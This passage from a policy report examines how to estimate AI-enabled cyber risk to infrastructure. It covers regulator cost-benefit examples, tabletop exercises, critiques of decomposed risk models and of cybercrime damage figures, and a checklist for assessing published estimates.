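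The survey's assumptions make the proprietary policy look better than it would be now. Respondents had to assume that open-weight models would stay no better than the best of August 2024, but open-weight models have stayed only months behind closed ones. The head-start policy is closer to what happened in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have not released their strongest models as open-weight, but other companies' open-weight models have the same effect a few months later. Defenders also got broader access than the survey assumed, because Anthropic's programme grew to about 200 organisations after respondents answered in mid-2025.

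### What operators and regulators can do

A developer decides who gets a model but has little influence over whether a waterworks takes its controllers off the internet. The operator can decide that and knows what an outage would cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utility has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $20 million, and that a new barrier costing $300,000 a year would prevent 80% of such attacks.

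| Effect of AI on the chance of an attack | Loss the barrier prevents each year | Worth $300,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $160,000 | No |
| Doubles it | $320,000 | Yes |
| Triples it | $480,000 | Yes |

The barrier pays for itself if AI makes an attack at least 1.9 times as likely, so the manager needs only reasonable confidence that the true multiplier is above 1.9. Raising the estimate from three to five would not change her decision.

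A regulator can also count losses that the utility does not bear. If the outage would cost the town's residents and businesses another $30 million, the barrier prevents $400,000 of damage a year even without AI, so the regulator already has a case for requiring or subsidising it. The regulator can compare utilities and send help to the most exposed, which a developer cannot do because it lacks the local data and the authority.

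Governments are not yet well prepared for this. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes simulated crises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed a fictional AI model that criminals were exploiting. Then a competing open-weight model with the same abilities appeared, and the government lost its leverage over the technology.

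The officials spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on the triggers beforehand. They could not decide what to protect first because they did not know how exposed their infrastructure was. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, regular reviews of national defences, and their own experts to test models. Shamir and colleagues add that public funding and contracts would give governments leverage to get more information from developers.

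Governments can also widen defenders' access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that company programmes such as Project Glasswing are too limited and that the US government should lead an expansion. A regulator that knows which utilities and suppliers are most exposed could choose participants better than an AI company could.

Restricting a model directly is a blunter option that works only on closed models. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, for all users after a US export-control directive. A successor, Fable 5.1, came out in September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

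Regulators should also look further ahead than developers. Halstead and Righetti argue that a developer setting thresholds for misuse should count only the harm of the next 6–12 months, because after that open-weight models will offer attackers the same help. They also cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of two to six each year, while the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. Together these would make an equally capable model about 3 to 17 times cheaper to train each year. As algorithms improve, a law that applies only above a fixed amount of computing would miss many later models of the same ability. A regulator approving a water controller that will run for twenty years should assume that, for most of that time, attackers will have abilities that companies now restrict.

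## How far can the estimates be trusted?

A limit on expected harm is only useful if someone can estimate that harm reasonably well. Nobody has yet checked the main models of AI-enabled attacks against later incidents, and SaferAI lists this among the work still to do. So far, the evidence about the models' reliability is indirect, and comes from arguments about the method and from how accurate earlier forecasts and damage figures have proved.

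### One broad question or fifty narrow ones

SaferAI divided the risk from ransomware gangs into factors and asked each expert for 50 estimates per round. Some critics think it would have been better to ask only how much damage the AI system would add in a year, given everything known about it.

An expert who answers that question can allow for things the formula leaves out. For example, more gangs will try an attack that turns out to be very profitable, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. The critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions, because if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the modeller has decided for them.

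SaferAI replies that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. It also cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates when they broke a problem into parts. People who answer the broad question may be picturing different attacks, in which case some of their disagreement is about what the question means. A hospital also can't use a single total to decide which step of an attack to block.

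But SaferAI acknowledges that combining the parts may introduce as much error as the narrow questions remove, and it has not compared the two approaches. It could link the factors statistically, for example by assuming more attempts when attacks are more profitable, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

Decomposed risk models have a precedent in nuclear safety. In 1975 a US government study, WASH-1400, estimated the risk of reactor accidents from the probabilities of individual failures. Regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the study had traced much of the risk to seemingly minor events, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such events. This is a good argument for using a decomposed model to find weak points. It is a weaker argument for trusting its total risk estimates in cybersecurity, because attackers, unlike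 faulty valves, might change their behaviour in response to a published study.

Halstead and Righetti used both direct estimates and a model in their study of worms. They argue that if the direct estimates differ systematically from the model's, the experts may think the model is missing something. A direct question is also quicker to answer, so researchers can ask more people. But the model shows which factor people disagree about, and therefore which one most needs research.

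Direct estimates are not a safe fallback, however. In the worm survey they gave a baseline that Halstead and Righetti considered implausibly high.

They kept their own model to three factors for each class of attacker: capability, willingness and damage. They cite research in forecasting and econometrics which found that simple models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are sparse. Each extra factor also gives the modeller another choice that readers will struggle to check, and errors in different factors are often related. An example with invented error sizes shows why that last point matters:

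| Model | Typical error in the total if the factors' errors are unrelated | Error if they all go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 | 1.8 times | 6.2 times |

The detailed model does slightly better in the first column, where errors are unrelated and partly cancel, but much worse in the second, where they are related. SaferAI asked its ransomware experts about ten factors, and an expert who underestimates AI in general will probably underestimate its effect on most of them.

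A decomposed model is therefore better for deciding which step to test or defend. For the total, an analyst should also get a direct estimate and treat any gap between the two as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Attackers who react to defences

SaferAI's formula resembles one that the US Department of Homeland Security used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

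Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations between the three. Attackers learn and adapt, so a change in vulnerability can change the threat. He argued that, for related reasons, the risks of separate targets can't simply be added together, and ranking targets by score is a poor way to divide a budget.

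Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang makes ten attempts a year on two waterworks, and that each success costs $10 million. Eight attempts are on plant A, where each has a 50% chance of success, and two are on plant B, where each has a 40% chance. The available budget can cut the success rate to 10% at plant A alone, or to 25% at both plants.

| Defence | Yearly harm if attackers don't react | Yearly harm if they all choose the weaker plant |
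|---|---|---|
| None | $48 million | $50 million |
| Spend everything on A | $16 million | $40 million |
| Share it between A and B | $25 million | $25 million |

Multiplying the factors while holding the number of attempts fixed makes spending the whole budget on A look best, with a saving of $32 million. If the attackers move to B, that choice actually saves $10 million, and splitting the budget is better.

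Game-theoretic models deal with this in two stages. The analyst first works out the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. In the example, this means comparing the defences by the last column.

Attackers may also know things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. The attacker wants the best chance of success and may be able to investigate the plans before choosing. Their numbers give these average losses:

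| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can find out whether B will work | Attacker can find out about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker picks A if both plans would work. For a defender who doesn't know which column applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the split, though it loses an extra 60,000 lives on average if the attacker knows nothing.

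AI probably makes the last two columns more realistic for infrastructure, because agents that can scan networks with little effort let an attacker see which utilities are open to attack before committing to a plan.

Publishing an estimate can make it wrong, because attackers may read it and change their plans. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the middle one, assuming that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two won't work. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. A regulator that publishes a list of the weakest waterworks should expect some attackers to use it to choose targets.

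Ezell, one of the formula's defenders, replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

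They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. Their claim that better analysis is "easy" is also doubtful for cyberattacks. A game-theoretic model needs the attackers' goals, costs and information, and there may be tens of thousands of attackers who differ in these.

The critique matters most when an analyst uses the formula to choose between targets or defences. It matters less for estimates of how much AI raises the overall danger, provided that AI improves attackers' chances at every target by about the same proportion. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant, so their models can't show which targets attackers would switch to if utilities in one region improved their security.

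### Forecasts that aged within months

Respondents to the worm survey expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031 (the median expert) or 2029 (the median superforecaster), and within months the study described both dates as conservative. Neither forecast has strictly failed, but the respondents thought this level was three to five years away. One possible reason for the misjudgement is that the survey gave them little feedback on their errors. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were scored, but many of the survey's questions concerned hypothetical situations, so nobody could score the answers.

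AISI's 2025 estimate of how fast AI is progressing to longer hacking tasks also proved too slow. The original estimate was that the length of task AI can complete doubles every eight months, and the revised figure is 4.7 months. If a dangerous ability requires tasks 64 times as long as AI can complete now, or six doublings, it would arrive in four years at the original rate and in 28 months at the revised one.

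A model tied to a benchmark score has the advantage of not depending on a date. SaferAI's models estimate the risk if AI can solve certain tasks, whenever that happens. But misjudging the pace of AI progress still affects them in several ways.

Experts had to imagine the systems at the top of the scale, since none existed yet. Those who misjudged how soon such systems would arrive may also have misjudged what they could do. The risk attached to a score should also change from year to year, but SaferAI's models keep it fixed. An AI system that solves every task in 2026 would face utilities that have had little time to prepare, while one that does so in 2031 might face better defences, or the same ones with five more years of known flaws.

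The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. In the human experts' estimates, attackers' gains rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Murray and colleagues can't tell whether BountyBench tests more relevant skills or whether the five tasks they took from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

An analyst who uses a threat model based on benchmark scores should rerun it when a major new AI system appears, and should be suspicious of any result near the top of the benchmark's scale.

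### What the damage figures are worth

Most of these models end by multiplying by the damage from an attack, and the published figures for cyber damage are poor. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some of the variation comes from different definitions of cybercrime, and some probably comes from security companies, which gain publicity from large numbers.

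Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) gives one of the largest figures, a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025. The publisher describes it as "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. If $6 trillion grows by 15% a year, it reaches $10.5 trillion in four years, so the figure looks like an extrapolation rather than a count of losses.

Lukosiute and colleagues made their own estimate by scaling up a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals to the whole world, then adding spending on security. The total is about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion spent on security. Such surveys include victims who never report a crime, but scaling up from two rich countries may misrepresent the rest of the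 world. The report's summary gives a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while its outline gives a range of $200–550 billion.

The baseline decides how alarming a given amount of help from AI looks. Suppose that a company would take extra precautions if AI added $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime:

| Baseline cost of cybercrime | Increase that adds $100 billion |
|---|---|
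| $100 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |
| $10.5 trillion | About 1% |

To cross the threshold, AI would have to double cybercrime on the first line but increase it only slightly on the last. The company also could not check afterwards whether it had crossed the threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to show such an increase directly. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware and criminals' discussions of AI tools.

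Their total is also the wrong baseline for attacks on infrastructure. To keep the estimate manageable, they left out idle staff, lost revenue, public services that people couldn't use, and deaths. These make up most of the harm when a pipeline closes or a hospital loses its records.

Figures for single attacks are no better. The dataset of past worms that Halstead and Righetti used attributes $65 billion of damage to SoBig, in 2003, and $67 billion to MyDoom, in 2004. They consider both substantial overestimates, because nobody can trace how the original sources reached them. A simple division supports this:

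MyDoom: $67 billion ÷ 500,000 computers = $134,000 per computer

NotPetya: $10 billion ÷ 670,000 computers ≈ $15,000 per computer

MyDoom mostly clogged networks and did not destroy data as NotPetya did, so it is hard to see how each MyDoom infection could have cost nine times as much as a NotPetya infection. An analyst who accepted the two older figures would greatly overestimate the damage from a typical worm, and would overestimate the expected yearly harm by the same factor.

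Even an accurate estimate of average losses can mislead, because a few disasters may account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues asked experts for a best guess and a plausible range, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to judge extremes this way. They suggest modelling rare, very costly attacks separately. For a grid operator, the chance that losses exceed $1 billion is probably more useful than an average.

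### Human experts and simulated ones

The human experts in SaferAI's study disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities did not grow in the same way.

Estimates of how much AI increases the number of attackers vary more than estimates of how much it raises their chance of success. Part of this difference reflects real uncertainty, but part may arise because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.67, while the number of gangs has no such cap and could grow from ten to 12 or to 1,000. Close agreement on a probability is therefore weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate than it looks.

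Simulated experts were used because the human estimates for a single scenario took eight weeks and about $10,000. A few low estimates are enough to explain the simulated experts' much lower totals. If they put two quantities 70% below the human estimates, the largest gap for any quantity, their total is about one-eleventh of the human total.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest this could reflect real agreement or too little variety in the five personas. The second seems more likely, since one model played all five. As the imagined AI improved, the humans gave more weight to extreme outcomes, but the simulated experts did not. Their narrow ranges are so a poor guide to the worst case, and SaferAI's two electricity scenarios rely entirely on their estimates.

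The human experts are not a reliable benchmark either. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should give a wide range, to allow for being wrong. Murray and colleagues scored how well each expert did this, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some outliers were evidently very confident. If the human experts underestimated AI in 2025, as the forecasts suggest, the simulated experts probably underestimated it more.

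### Checks for a published estimate

A reader without any special data can still test a published figure.

1. Find the baseline and its date. "AI doubles the risk" could mean double the risk of 2019 or double that of last year, when attackers already had capable models.

2. Redo the multiplication, then change one factor at a time to the lowest and highest values that the authors consider plausible. If one factor moves the total tenfold, the evidence for that factor largely determines how far to trust the result.

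3. Divide the damage by the number of victims, computers or days without service, and compare the result with a well-documented attack.

4. Check which harms the figure includes. Many leave out deaths and lost services.

5. See whether the number of attempts changes when the defences do. If it doesn't, the estimate is a bad basis for choosing which plant to protect.

6. Count the people behind the judgements, and find out how the authors chose them, whether any were simulated, and whether the publisher sells a remedy.

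7. Look for a second estimate that someone reached by another route. If both say that AI triples the risk but they differ tenfold on the risk today, the tripling deserves more trust than either total.

8. Work out what would count against the estimate. The worm study's authors put the baseline chance of a major worm at about 4% a year. At that rate, 17 years without one would be about as likely as not, so a few quiet years prove nothing. The median answers of their experts imply 38% a year. If that is right, five quiet years in a row have only a 9% chance, and the figure could look doubtful by the early 2030s.
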